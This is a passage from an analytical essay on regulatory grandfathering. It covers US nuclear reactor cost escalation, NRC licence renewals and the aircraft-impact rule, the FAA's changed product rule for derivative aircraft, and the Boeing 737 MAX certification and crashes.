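The second doubling looks too large. By Cohen's figures, inflation and interest multiplied the cost of a project by 1.45 over an eight-year build started in 1973, and by 3.2 over a twelve-year build started in 1980, when prices were rising three times as fast. If the multiplier compounds steadily, stretching construction from 7 to 12 years alone adds about 26 percent at the 1973 rate and 62 percent at the 1980 rate, less than a doubling in both cases.

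Cohen also gives growth rates for the basic cost of building a plant, which excludes interest and inflation during construction. The last column below is adjusted for general inflation, which averaged 5.7 percent a year.

| Type of project | Yearly rise in cost, 1976–88 | Total rise after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical nuclear project | 13.6 percent | About 140 percent |
| Best-run nuclear projects | 8.4 percent | About 35 percent |
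| Coal plant | 7.7 percent | About 25 percent |

The costs of the best nuclear projects rose only a little faster than those of coal plants, even though these projects had the same regulator as typical nuclear ones. Cohen attributes this to some builders anticipating new rules better and some plants happening to have more room for extra equipment. But if good management could avoid most of the increase, regulation was not the only cause.

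The Atomic Energy Commission regulated reactors before the NRC. In 1973, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*, it blamed regulatory changes and licensing delays, but also late equipment, a shortage of skilled workers, falling productivity and inflation.

International comparisons might help to separate these causes. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected overnight costs, which leave out interest, for 349 reactors in seven countries. Because cost trends differed between countries, they concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

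American reactors begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, and those begun ten years later cost nine times as much, according to the Institute for Progress. Much of the increase came before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. The Cato Institute reports that costs rose 190 percent among the 48 reactors finished before the accident, so rules adopted afterward cannot have caused that increase.

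Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that overnight costs leave out the expense of delay. They added that the French figures omitted €10 billion of engineering and other costs, and that the earliest American reactors were too small to compare with later ones. Only South Korea's costs appeared to fall in the modern period, and those figures came from the country's nuclear utility and were not independently audited.

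Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that their critics had confused trends in actual costs with the gap between estimates and final costs. This doesn't answer the objection about interest. But including interest would not necessarily weaken the case against regulation, because delay is one of the main ways that changing rules raise costs.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, looked for causes in detailed construction accounts. For all four standard American designs with enough plants to compare, costs rose as utilities built more plants, and for three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. Industry forecasts usually assume the opposite, that repeating a design makes it cheaper.

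The researchers then divided the cost of one design into 61 accounts. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 percent of the cost increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. These figures come from a government database whose compilers blamed new regulations, designers' reactions to them, rework, rigid quality checks and low morale.

Crews were also getting less done. The amount of steel or concrete that workers installed per hour fell five to six times faster on nuclear sites than in construction generally, with a steep drop between 1979 and 1980. In interviews, workers said they were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing materials and tools, crowded work areas and clashing schedules. A rule that forces a redesign halfway through construction can cause all of these problems, even though they look like management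 failures.

Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated how much each cause contributed to rising costs only for the containment building, whose direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute roughly 30 percent of the increase to safety checks that interrupted work on site, another 30 percent to research and redesign, and the remaining 40 percent or so to other declines in how well crews worked. Some of the redesign was also for safety. By 2017 the steel shell was five times thicker because a new passive cooling system required it to stand apart from the surrounding concrete.

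Safety requirements explain at least 30 percent of the increase in the containment building's cost. The share for a whole plant could be higher or lower, since the containment's direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of the total. For plants under construction around 1979, when the rules were changing quickly, regulation may well explain more than half of the increase. Cohen's fourfold increase is best treated as an upper limit.

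Some of the new requirements had good reasons behind them. Cohen says that, apart from the lessons of Three Mile Island, no technical discovery justified tighter rules. But the Regulatory Assistance Project (2008) points to flaws found in emergency cooling systems in 1971 and to a 1975 fire that destroyed safety cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Without the resulting changes, reactors would have been cheaper but more dangerous.

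### The aircraft-impact rule

The rule changes of the 1970s affected plants at every stage of construction, and after Three Mile Island the NRC ordered changes at operating reactors too. The aircraft-impact rule of 2009 is a simpler case of grandfathering because it applies only to new reactors. An applicant must assess what would happen if a large airliner hit the plant, and show that the core would stay cooled or the containment would stay intact. The design must provide this protection with little action by the operators.

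The rule did not cover the 104 reactors then in operation. The NRC considered it an improvement beyond adequate protection, so extending it to them would normally have required the cost test for backfits. That test would have been hard to pass, because the agency had not quantified the rule's benefits and retrofits are expensive. Operating plants must still prepare for fires and explosions that destroy large areas of the site, including those an aircraft might cause, because the NRC considers that requirement necessary for adequate protection.

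On December 3, 2025, the NRC moved to put an expiry date on the aircraft rule, in a package that would take effect automatically unless it drew serious objections. Six submissions, including ones from the states of Nevada and New York, raised such objections. The agency withdrew that part of the package in January, then adopted it in April as *The Sunset Rule* (2026). The aircraft rule will lapse on April 8, 2027, unless the NRC invites comments on its costs and benefits and then extends it, for up to five years at a time.

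The NRC no longer expects the benefits of its aircraft-impact rule for new reactors to justify the costs. In 2009 it assumed that new reactors would be large, with thick containments that already protected well against aircraft, so applicants would mostly be paying for analysis. Many companies now want to build smaller reactors without such containments, and strengthening them would cost much more. These reactors also have less built-in protection against a crash, but the NRC says they are physically smaller and less likely to release radioactive material with much force.

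The NRC also plans to make every future regulation expire within five years, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (2025). That would work against ratcheting, because a requirement would lapse unless the agency decided to keep it.

### From 40 years to 80

An American reactor's first licence lasts up to 40 years. According to POWER, the NRC says this limit was based on financial and antitrust reasons, not safety ones. Owners can renew the licence for up to 20 years at a time, which can extend a plant's life to 60 years and then to 80.

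A plant with a renewed licence doesn't have to meet the standards for a new plant. It keeps its licensing basis, the set of requirements and commitments that applies to it, including any backfits since it opened. The NRC reasons that its regular oversight already keeps this basis adequate, so the safety review for renewal can concentrate on ageing. Owners must show how they will manage wear in long-lived parts that don't move, such as the reactor vessel, the containment and electrical cables. Routine testing and maintenance are supposed to catch problems in pumps and other moving equipment.

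The NRC has chosen not to end the exemption for old designs when a reactor's licence expires, though that would be a natural time to do so. It granted the first renewal in 2000, to Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, and has since renewed the licences of most of the country's roughly 95 reactors. In December 2019, it first allowed reactors to run for up to 80 years in total, approving two at Turkey Point in Florida. By spring 2025, it had approved at least twelve reactors at six power stations to run that long.

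Even closed reactors can keep their old licence terms. Palisades in Michigan shut down in 2022, and its new owner, Holtec, planned to dismantle it. In 2025 the NRC let the plant return to operating status under its existing licence. Constellation announced in 2024 that it would restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019, and sell the power to Microsoft. In 2025 NextEra announced plans to restart Duane Arnold in Iowa, closed since 2020, with Google as a customer.

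### Whether costly new reactors kept old ones open

In the replacement model described earlier, owners keep an old machine longer when a new one costs more. But a reactor's owner does not have to replace it with another reactor.

Suppose an old reactor costs $35 per megawatt-hour to run, including replacement parts. Power from a new reactor would cost $120, mostly to repay construction, and power from a new gas plant would cost $45. The owner keeps the old reactor. If lighter regulation halved the cost of power from a new reactor to $60, the owner would still keep the old one, whose construction is already paid for. If instead a fall in gas prices cut the cost of gas power to $30, the owner would close the old reactor and buy gas power.

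In the 2010s, cheap gas and renewable power put several old reactors at risk of early closure. Eash-Gates and colleagues counted four plants that had shut even though they might have obtained longer licences. Cheap gas also discouraged new construction. *Prospects for Nuclear Power* (Davis, 2011) describes applications in 2007 and 2008 for 24 new reactors, the first in almost three decades. Only two of these, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, have entered service. Electricity demand barely grew between the mid-2000s and about 2020, so utilities had little need for new plants of any kind.

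The reactors that stayed open had also become much better investments. American reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced around 90 percent since the early 2000s. A plant that improves this much spreads its fixed costs over 60 percent more electricity.

The sharp rise in reactor costs also came too early to explain why old reactors stayed open. Most of the reactors operating in 1979 were less than ten years old, so they were not due for replacement. The cancelled projects would mainly have met growing demand or displaced coal. Koomey and colleagues note that 40 percent of the cancellations came before Three Mile Island. Cohen says coal power had become cheaper than power from the newest reactors. Ratcheting may therefore have prolonged the lives of old coal plants more than those of old reactors. That would fit Huber's argument that keeping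 a new product out leaves an older and sometimes more harmful one in use.

The cost of new reactors has mattered more in the last few years because technology companies want steady, low-carbon electricity. They can't get it from an ordinary gas plant, so old reactors compete more directly with new ones. The Institute for Progress put Vogtle's likely cost at around $8,000 per kilowatt before financing and nearly double that with financing. At such prices, an owner can spend a great deal on repairing an old reactor and still offer cheaper power than a new one. Regulation explains only part of Vogtle's cost. According to Eash-Gates and colleagues, crews at Vogtle and an abandoned project in South Carolina placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than expected under industry guidelines.

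### Safety as the fleet aged

By the usual measures, American reactors became safer to operate as they got older. A typical reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, but the average has been below one since the early 2000s. Each shutdown puts stress on equipment and relies on the safety systems to work. Better training, better maintenance and the changes after Three Mile Island all probably helped, and they outweighed whatever harm ageing did to these figures.

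Some ageing problems don't show up in shutdown counts until they are serious. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the high-pressure water. The plant had been running normally until its scheduled refuelling.

The average also improves when bad plants leave the fleet. Crystal River in Florida never reopened after its containment cracked in 2009, during work to replace its steam generators. Other reactors are still running in their fifth decade partly because their owners found them worth repairing, so their record doesn't show that every reactor can safely run that long.

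Severe accidents are too rare for operating records to show whether ageing has made reactors riskier. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 20,000 chance of a severe accident each year. A fleet of 95 would then have an 89 percent chance of going 25 years without one. If ageing doubled the risk, the chance would still be 79 percent, so a clean record is weak evidence that the risk hasn't grown.

Engineers instead estimate accident risk by calculating how combinations of equipment failures could damage the core. By these estimates, recent designs such as Vogtle's are typically at least ten times safer than the old fleet, in part because their cooling can keep working without pumps or outside power. The estimates for new designs have had little testing in practice. Even so, an old reactor can be much safer than it was in 1980 but still more dangerous than a new one would be.

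## How a derivative aircraft keeps older rules

Old reactors eventually close, but a manufacturer can keep building new aircraft partly under old rules if it develops them from an old design.

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of a design. The manufacturer has to show that the design meets the airworthiness standards in force on the date of its application, which form the certification basis. The manufacturer of a large airliner can rely on that date for five years. If certification takes longer, the manufacturer has to accept a later date, so it can't apply early and keep old standards indefinitely.

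A manufacturer that later wants to change the design can apply to amend the certificate. Other companies, such as one that fits medical equipment to helicopters, apply for a supplemental type certificate. The same rules determine which standards apply in both cases.

### How the presumption changed

Until the early 1940s, a manufacturer that wanted to offer an aircraft with a different engine needed a new type certificate and had to meet current standards. According to the FAA's account in the Federal Register (2000), this was no great burden because the standards hardly changed from year to year. When technology and standards began to change quickly, the FAA's predecessor decided to require a new certificate only for very extensive design changes. For lesser changes, the applicant could usually choose between the design's original standards and the current ones.

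The FAA had little power to insist on current standards for derivative aircraft. It could apply a newer standard if the old ones did not adequately cover a novel feature, but not just to make an aircraft safer. Meanwhile, manufacturers launched fewer new designs and kept old ones in production longer. By 2000, some aircraft on sale had evolved from models the FAA had approved 25 years earlier.

The changed product rule of June 2000 reversed the presumption. An applicant must now meet the standards in force when it applies for the change, unless it shows that an exception applies. For light aircraft and small piston-engined helicopters, the FAA must still make the initial case for applying a newer standard. Airliner manufacturers were supposed to comply from December 2001, but the FAA later postponed the date.

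The FAA's stated reason for the rule was safety. A series of small changes can produce what is essentially a new aircraft, and the agency wanted it to be about as safe as a comparable new design. There was also international concern that derivatives had an unfair advantage over new designs, which had to meet all the latest standards. Fairchild Aircraft told the FAA that trade was the real issue. The agency replied that the trade concern had helped prompt the rule but was not its justification.

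### The decision, step by step

Sections 21.19 and 21.101 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations set out the test for major changes. It comes down to four questions:

1. Is the change so extensive that someone would have to check nearly the whole aircraft against the standards again? If so, the applicant needs a new type certificate, and the whole design must meet current standards.
2. If not, is the change significant? A change that isn't significant can keep the older standards.
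3. Which areas of the aircraft does a significant change affect? The other areas can keep the older standards.
4. In each affected area, would meeting the current standard add materially to safety, and would it be practical? If the answer to either part is no, the applicant can use an earlier version of the standard.

The applicant can never use standards older than those already in the design's certification basis, or older than any relevant standard the FAA has made retroactive.

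eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires a new certificate only when a change is extensive enough to need "a substantially complete investigation of compliance". Before 2000, a few changes, such as a different number of engines, automatically required a new certificate, but the FAA had granted so many exemptions that it dropped the list. The *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), written by an industry committee that advises the FAA, gives examples of how far a design can grow without a new certificate. Airbus increased the weight and thrust of its single-aisle airliners by about 30 percent. Cessna increased those of its 560XL business jet by up to 87 percent and made the fuselage and wingspan about 20 percent longer.

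A change is significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its original approval no longer hold. Examples in the FAA's guidance include reducing the number of pilots and replacing mechanical flight controls with electronic ones. Regulators have traditionally treated increases in weight or thrust as significant above about 10 percent.

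The 2000 rule referred to the whole "changed product". In 2012 the FAA replaced this wording with a reference to the change and the areas it affects. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the agency had never meant applicants to certify the entire aircraft again. An area can be affected even if nobody alters it. For example, a heavier aircraft puts more load on the same wing.

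Meeting a standard is impractical if the cost is out of proportion to the gain in safety. The FAA considers how often the hazard occurs, how severe it is, how well compliance would reduce it and what resources that would take. This resembles the cost test for nuclear backfits, but the NRC has to justify imposing a new requirement, while an aircraft manufacturer has to justify avoiding one.

Before adopting the rule, FAA staff estimated how it would have affected 227 recent applications. They judged that 49 percent of the changes were not significant and that another 10 percent would have qualified as impractical or of no material benefit. The other 41 percent would have had to meet later standards, mostly at an extra cost of less than 10 percent. But more than 60 percent of the applications came from firms with 1,500 employees or fewer, so the sample is weak evidence about new versions of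 airliners.

### A worked example

Suppose a manufacturer sells a twin-engine airliner certified under 1990 standards. In 2026 it applies to lengthen the fuselage by 15 percent and fit new engines with 20 percent more thrust. The aircraft keeps its metal structure, its wing and the position of its engines, and many of the old test results still apply, so it doesn't need a new type certificate. The change still counts as significant because the extra thrust is well over 10 percent.

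| Part of the aircraft | Effect of the change | Standards it must meet |
|---|---|---|
| Engines and their mountings | New | 2026 |
| Fuselage structure | New sections, and greater loads on the old ones | 2026 |
| Wing | Same parts, but greater loads | 2026 |
| Emergency exits | More passengers have to get out | 2026 |
| Rudder controls | Pilots need more rudder if one engine fails | 1990, because the 2026 standard is impractical |
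| Fuel-pump wiring | Carries more power, but already has nearly the same protection as under the 2026 standard | 1990, because the gain in safety is not material |
| Cockpit windows | None | 1990 |

Suppose the 2026 rudder standard would require the manufacturer to reroute control cables through the whole aircraft at a cost of $300 million. Engineers expect the change to prevent 0.02 accidents over the life of the fleet. If an accident costs $2 billion, the benefit is $40 million, and the manufacturer has a good case for an exception.

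The result depends on how many aircraft the manufacturer will sell. Most of the redesign cost is the same for 200 aircraft as for 2,000, but the benefit is ten times greater for the larger fleet. In this example the benefit would rise to $400 million, which would exceed the cost of the redesign if each aircraft cost no more to build. The FAA nevertheless said in 2000 that it considers the level of safety, not the number of items produced, when deciding whether a standard should apply.

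### Why manufacturers choose derivatives

The FAA recognised in 2000 that manufacturers preferred to modify old airliners partly because developing a new one is extremely expensive. A derivative can reuse drawings, factory tooling and many test results. It can also avoid the stricter non-safety rules on noise, emissions and fuel use that come with a new type certificate.

Airlines have their own reasons to want derivatives. An airline that flies the older version already has mechanics who know the aircraft and a stock of spare parts, many of which fit the new one. Pilots need a separate qualification, called a type rating, for each type of large aircraft, but if the FAA accepts that two versions are similar enough, pilots can fly both after a short course. This saves airlines money, but it gives the manufacturer a reason to make the new version handle like the old one, even where a different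 design would be better.

The rule discourages upgrades less than New Source Review does. One project at a coal plant can trigger a requirement for expensive new controls, whereas a significant change to an aircraft triggers current standards only for the areas it affects. But the threshold for a new type certificate is all or nothing, so a manufacturer close to it has a reason to stay just below it, perhaps by leaving out an improvement.

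### The case for derivatives

An older design has a service record. If thousands of aircraft have flown for decades without trouble from a part, redesigning that part to meet a new standard may achieve little. The FAA said in 2000 that a redesign could make the aircraft less safe, because new designs can have unexpected faults. The agency also said that old designs still in production had features that met the intent of most current standards, though nobody had required their makers to prove it.

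A derivative can also bring safety improvements into service sooner. Suppose a derivative could enter service in year 4 and prevent 8 deaths a year compared with the aircraft it replaces. A new design would prevent 10 a year but would not be ready until year 9. By then the derivative would have prevented 40 deaths, and the new design would need another 20 years to catch up. Strict rules for derivatives can therefore lead to more deaths if they delay a good upgrade. General aviation groups made a similar argument about modifications to small aircraft in comments on the FAA's 1997 proposal for the rule, but the FAA did not accept that the rule would discourage improvements.

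These benefits depend on what would have happened otherwise. If the manufacturer would have launched a new design at about the same time, the derivative has no head start. A clean service record is also weak evidence when failures are rare, as with reactors. One commenter on the 1997 proposal warned that an older version might not have flown enough for a rare hazard to appear. The agency replied that it would judge each version on its own record, which doesn't help if that record is too short.

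### How small changes add up

A manufacturer can split one large change into several small ones, but the FAA has to consider earlier changes when it decides whether a new one is significant. The Changed Product Rule ARC gives the example of a version 9 percent heavier than the original, followed by one 10 percent heavier again. The FAA would assess both increases together. The FAA starts counting again from zero once the affected areas meet the latest standards, which is reasonable because those areas no longer have an exemption.

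The test for a new type certificate has been weaker in practice. According to the committee, applicants have compared each new version with its predecessor. An international group of regulators says the original intention was to compare it with the first version, or with a later one that had gone through a complete check. If a manufacturer lengthens an aircraft by 15 percent four times, the last version is 15 percent longer than its predecessor but 75 percent longer than the first.

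The United Kingdom's Civil Aviation Authority objected that areas of an aircraft unaffected by any change could remain under outdated standards indefinitely. It wanted a point beyond which even those areas would have to comply with the latest safety improvements. Another commenter proposed a review every ten years, with any improvements required in newly built aircraft within three years of each review.

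The FAA rejected periodic reviews because an area's exemption depends only on whether the change affects that area. This reasoning is consistent with the rule, but it doesn't answer the complaint that an old standard may no longer be good enough. The FAA has other ways to address that. Whenever it adopts a new standard, it considers whether to apply the standard to newly built aircraft of old designs or to the existing fleet, and it can order owners to fix unsafe conditions.

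### The reform effort

After two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a derivative of a 1960s design, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. Section 117 required the FAA to work with foreign regulators to re-examine the approval of changed designs. The resulting international working group recommended measuring changes against a "reference type design", meaning the original or a later version that meets every current standard without exceptions. In April 2024 the FAA set up an industry committee to advise on these ideas.

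The committee's December 2024 report made 14 recommendations. For airliners, it proposed requiring a new type certificate when at least three of these five things have changed:

- the main configuration or construction, such as the position of the wing or engines
- the airframe, such as a fuselage more than 40 percent longer or a wing area more than 30 percent different
- many critical systems, or the way the crew interacts with them
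- the operating principle of the engines
- thrust or maximum take-off weight, by more than 45 percent

This would still allow a lot of growth. If each of the four 15 percent stretches came with 10 percent more thrust, the last version would be 75 percent longer than the first and have 46 percent more thrust, but it would meet only two of the five conditions.

The committee also disliked having a separate reference type design. If regulators adopted one, the committee wanted manufacturers to be able to add new reference versions that kept some older standards, as long as those versions met the safety objectives of the current standards. It argued that stricter conditions would discourage manufacturers from updating their designs. But each new reference version would restart the count of accumulated changes.

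The proposal itself includes grandfathering. Manufacturers would have five years to apply for changes under the existing approach. Designs already near or past the new threshold could then grow by up to another 10 percent in measures such as length, weight and thrust.

The FAA asked for clarifications in July 2025, and the committee answered in July 2026. Its *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026) mostly proposes definitions and guidance, but one recommendation could weaken the rule. The FAA currently considers how much the relevant standards have evolved when it decides whether a change is significant, and the committee wants it to stop. This would make classification more predictable, but a wide gap between old and new standards would no longer be a reason to apply the new ones.

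Of the committee's 23 voting members, 16 approved the addendum as written and 6, including Boeing's representative, approved it with comments or exceptions. The remaining member, Piper, did not submit a ballot. This agreement is less impressive because every voting member represented a company or trade association in the industry. Regulators observed the earlier discussions but had no vote.

Section 21.19 still had its June 2000 wording in late May 2026, and the FAA does not appear to have proposed changes to it or to section 21.101 since. In June the FAA proposed updating its standards for airliners and their engines so that applicants would need fewer exemptions and special conditions. It expects certification to become cheaper for both new and changed designs. That would weaken the preference for derivatives only if it saved manufacturers more on new designs than on changed ones.

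## The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the most notorious derivative aircraft because two crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board. The software that pushed both aircraft into their final dives was new, so it had to meet current standards, although critics say the crashes show the danger of repeatedly updating a 1960s design under rules that let much of it stay the same.

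### From the 1967 certificate to the MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967, and Boeing has added versions to the same type certificate ever since. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the MAX was the twelfth derivative and began the fourth generation. Boeing calls the third generation the Next Generation, or NG. The FAA approved the first MAX, the MAX 8, in March 2017, and it began carrying passengers in May.

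The 737 has grown from about 29 metres long in its original version to about 44 metres in the MAX 10, the largest version.

Boeing launched the MAX in August 2011 because Airbus was already winning large orders for the A320neo, a version of an existing airliner with more efficient engines. Under the changed product rule, the MAX's new engines and other changed parts had to meet the standards of 2012, when Boeing applied, unless the FAA accepted an exception. The FAA let the MAX keep an old arrangement of rudder cables that debris from a burst engine could cut, although several of its own specialists objected. But the exception for cockpit warnings mattered most in the later debate.

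### The crew-alerting exception

The current rule on pilot alerts dates from 2010 and ranks them by urgency. The most urgent must reach pilots through two senses, such as sight and hearing, according to The Columbian's *Boeing may ask Congress to extend MAX 10 exemption from safety rule*. Pilots must also be able to silence a false alert that distracts them.

In the early 1980s, Boeing introduced the Engine Indicating and Crew Alerting System (EICAS), which does much of what the rule now requires. It displays a written message when something fails, usually with a recommended action. The 737 is the only Boeing airliner family without it.

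According to an engineer's complaint described in AviationPros' *Boeing pushed FAA to relax 737 MAX certification requirements for crew alerts*, Boeing considered EICAS for the MAX and worked out the necessary changes, but rejected it because of the cost. The company then asked the FAA to excuse the MAX from parts of the alerting rule, arguing that full compliance was impractical. The FAA waived four clauses in April 2014. The waiver was an exception under the changed product rule, so it did not require the public notice and chance for outsiders to comment that an exemption would have.

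Boeing relied mainly on the 737's service record of 321 million flight hours by 2011. It had to explain three fatal crashes between 2005 and 2009 in which the alerting system played a part. The worst killed 121 people on a Helios Airways flight, after the pilots misunderstood a horn that warned of falling cabin pressure because the same sound warned of a different problem. The other two crashes killed 97 people. Boeing pointed out that it had since designed a fix for each of the three faults.

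Boeing also argued that pilots would fly a mixture of old and new 737s for years, and that different alerting systems might confuse them. It estimated that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion, including the redesign and new training and documents for a system that 75,000 pilots used.

A rough calculation suggests that Boeing's argument was not absurd. The three crashes killed 218 people in ten years, or about 22 a year. If each death prevented is worth $9 million, about what the Transportation Department assumed at the time, preventing all these deaths would be worth $196 million a year. A $10 billion upgrade would take 51 years to pay for itself, even without discounting. An FAA engineer who spoke to the reporters anonymously called it "not a totally invalid argument".

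But the calculation counts only deaths and relies on Boeing's own cost estimate, which outsiders could not challenge. It also assumes that future accidents would resemble past ones. Boeing had fixed each known problem only after people died, and the FAA had not made two of the three fixes mandatory. The record of older 737s was poor evidence of how pilots would cope with a false alarm in an aircraft with new flight-control software.

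### What MCAS did

The original 737 had narrow engines and sat close to the ground. The MAX's engines are much wider, so Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. When the aircraft's nose is high, the engine casings produce extra lift ahead of the centre of gravity, which tends to push the nose up further. Certification standards require the controls to become harder to pull as an aircraft approaches a stall, but in some conditions the MAX's controls would have become lighter.

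Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that made the MAX handle more like the NG. It worked as follows:

1. A sensor on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.
2. If the reading was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
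3. If the pilots countered this with the electric switches on the control column, MCAS stopped. It could start again five seconds later if the reading was still too high.

A sensor stuck at a high reading could therefore make MCAS push the nose down again and again during normal flight.

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a version that also worked at low speed, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Each activation could now move it by up to 2.5 degrees, compared with 0.6 in the original design.

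Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond to this kind of malfunction within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds and described the result as "catastrophic". Four Boeing employees knew of the result while representing the FAA, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the agency. FAA rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. Boeing could rely on a single sensor only because it had rated an MCAS malfunction as less than catastrophic.

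The MAX was also supposed to alert pilots when its two sensors disagreed. The alert did not work on most of the fleet, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft after discovering the fault.

### Keeping pilots out of the simulator

Boeing wanted 737 NG pilots to be able to switch to the MAX after a short computer course. Simulator sessions are expensive, and airlines have to take pilots off flights for them. In its 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, which flew only 737s, Boeing promised a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest's first order was for 150 aircraft, so a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing $150 million on that order alone.

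This aim affected what Boeing put in the aircraft. In 2013, an engineer proposed a computer-based airspeed indicator that pilots could compare with the ordinary one, as on Boeing's 787. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have required simulator training.

The minutes of a June 2013 Boeing meeting record a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". Employees therefore planned to describe it to regulators as an addition to the speed trim system, an existing feature that also moved the stabiliser. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan.

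In March 2016, a few hours after the managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove the system from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash, and pilots flew the MAX without knowing that MCAS existed. The committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the managers' approval with its request to the FAA.

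### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air MAX 8 took off from Denpasar, Indonesia, with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor that a mechanic had just installed. MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the electric power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings but did not mention cutting the power in the maintenance log.

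The next day, a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and after 13 minutes the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX 8 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. One sensor again failed, and MCAS activated four times. This aircraft had no known faults before the flight, which makes it harder to blame the crashes on poor maintenance at Lion Air. Boeing and the FAA had issued instructions after the first crash, so the pilots knew more about MCAS than the Lion Air crew had, but they still could not recover.

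The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and others had done so. It lifted the order in November 2020. By then Boeing had redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high reading, and the FAA required simulator training.

### How far the old rules were to blame

The crew-alerting exception probably made the emergencies harder to handle. On both flights, the faulty sensor set off the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The Ethiopian pilots also heard repeated warnings that they were too low and a loud clacking that meant they were too fast. Lights indicated that their speed and altitude readings were unreliable. They had no way to stop the stick shaker, because the FAA had excused the MAX from the requirement to provide one.

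The committee's staff thought EICAS might have reduced the confusion. A later expert report to the FAA, quoted in AviationPros' *As Boeing Pushes for Exemption for MAX 10, Report to FAA Critiques*, called the exception "a critical link" in the accidents and in Boeing's decision to limit what it disclosed about MCAS. The point about disclosure is plausible if EICAS would have required simulator training anyway, because Boeing would then have had little to gain from playing down MCAS.

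In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, criticised how the FAA had assessed the MAX's changes. It recommended that regulators consider the effect of each change on the whole aircraft and its crew. Engineers who assess new software on its own may miss how a sensor fault will affect pilots already dealing with several old-fashioned alarms.

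The other explanation is that Boeing and the FAA did not apply current standards properly. MCAS was new, so it was subject to the ordinary system safety rules despite the 737's age. A correct assessment would have ruled out dependence on a single sensor. In 2015, a Boeing employee who represented the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure, but Boeing did not change the design.

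These employees belonged to a programme that lets manufacturers do certification work on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure". The Transportation Department's Inspector General reported in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The Inspector General also criticised the FAA's guidance on adding new technology to existing models, so the investigation's findings give some support to both explanations.

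There is also strong evidence of concealment. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decide on training. The company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, although a jury later acquitted one of the two pilots.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, but they relied heavily on Boeing's own emails and minutes. Their broadest conclusion, that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the regulatory system was flawed, is weaker than their detailed findings. It relies on suggestions by both Boeing and the FAA that the MAX complied with the regulations, but the FAA had accepted MCAS as compliant on the basis of an assessment that underestimated the danger. The crashes therefore do not show that the written standards would have failed if Boeing had applied them correctly.

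If Boeing had kept the old cockpit but had designed MCAS to compare both sensors, a bad reading would still have set off false alarms, but MCAS would not have pushed the nose down, and the pilots would probably have landed safely. If Boeing had instead installed EICAS and left MCAS alone, the crews would have had fewer distracting alerts but faced the same repeated dives. Some crews might have recovered, but the aircraft would still have been dangerous. On this comparison, the design and assessment of MCAS mattered more than the alerting exception.

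Boeing's decision to build a derivative had a wider influence than the exception alone. It explains why Boeing put large engines on a low airframe and wanted the plane to fly like the 737 NG. But these choices came mainly from development costs, competition with Airbus and the expense of training pilots. Applying every current airworthiness standard would have changed Boeing's incentives only if it had made simulator training unavoidable or a new design more attractive.

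### Congress trades a deadline for retrofits

The certification reform law of December 27, 2020 barred the FAA from approving any airliner without a modern crew alerting system after December 27, 2022. The MAX 8 and MAX 9 already had approval, so only the MAX 7 (the smallest version) and the MAX 10 risked missing the deadline.

Neither was ready in time. If Congress had kept the deadline, Boeing would have had to cancel the MAX 10 or give it a different alerting system from the rest of the family. A different system would have weakened one of the plane's main attractions for airlines, which was that they could use the same pilots and procedures for every MAX.

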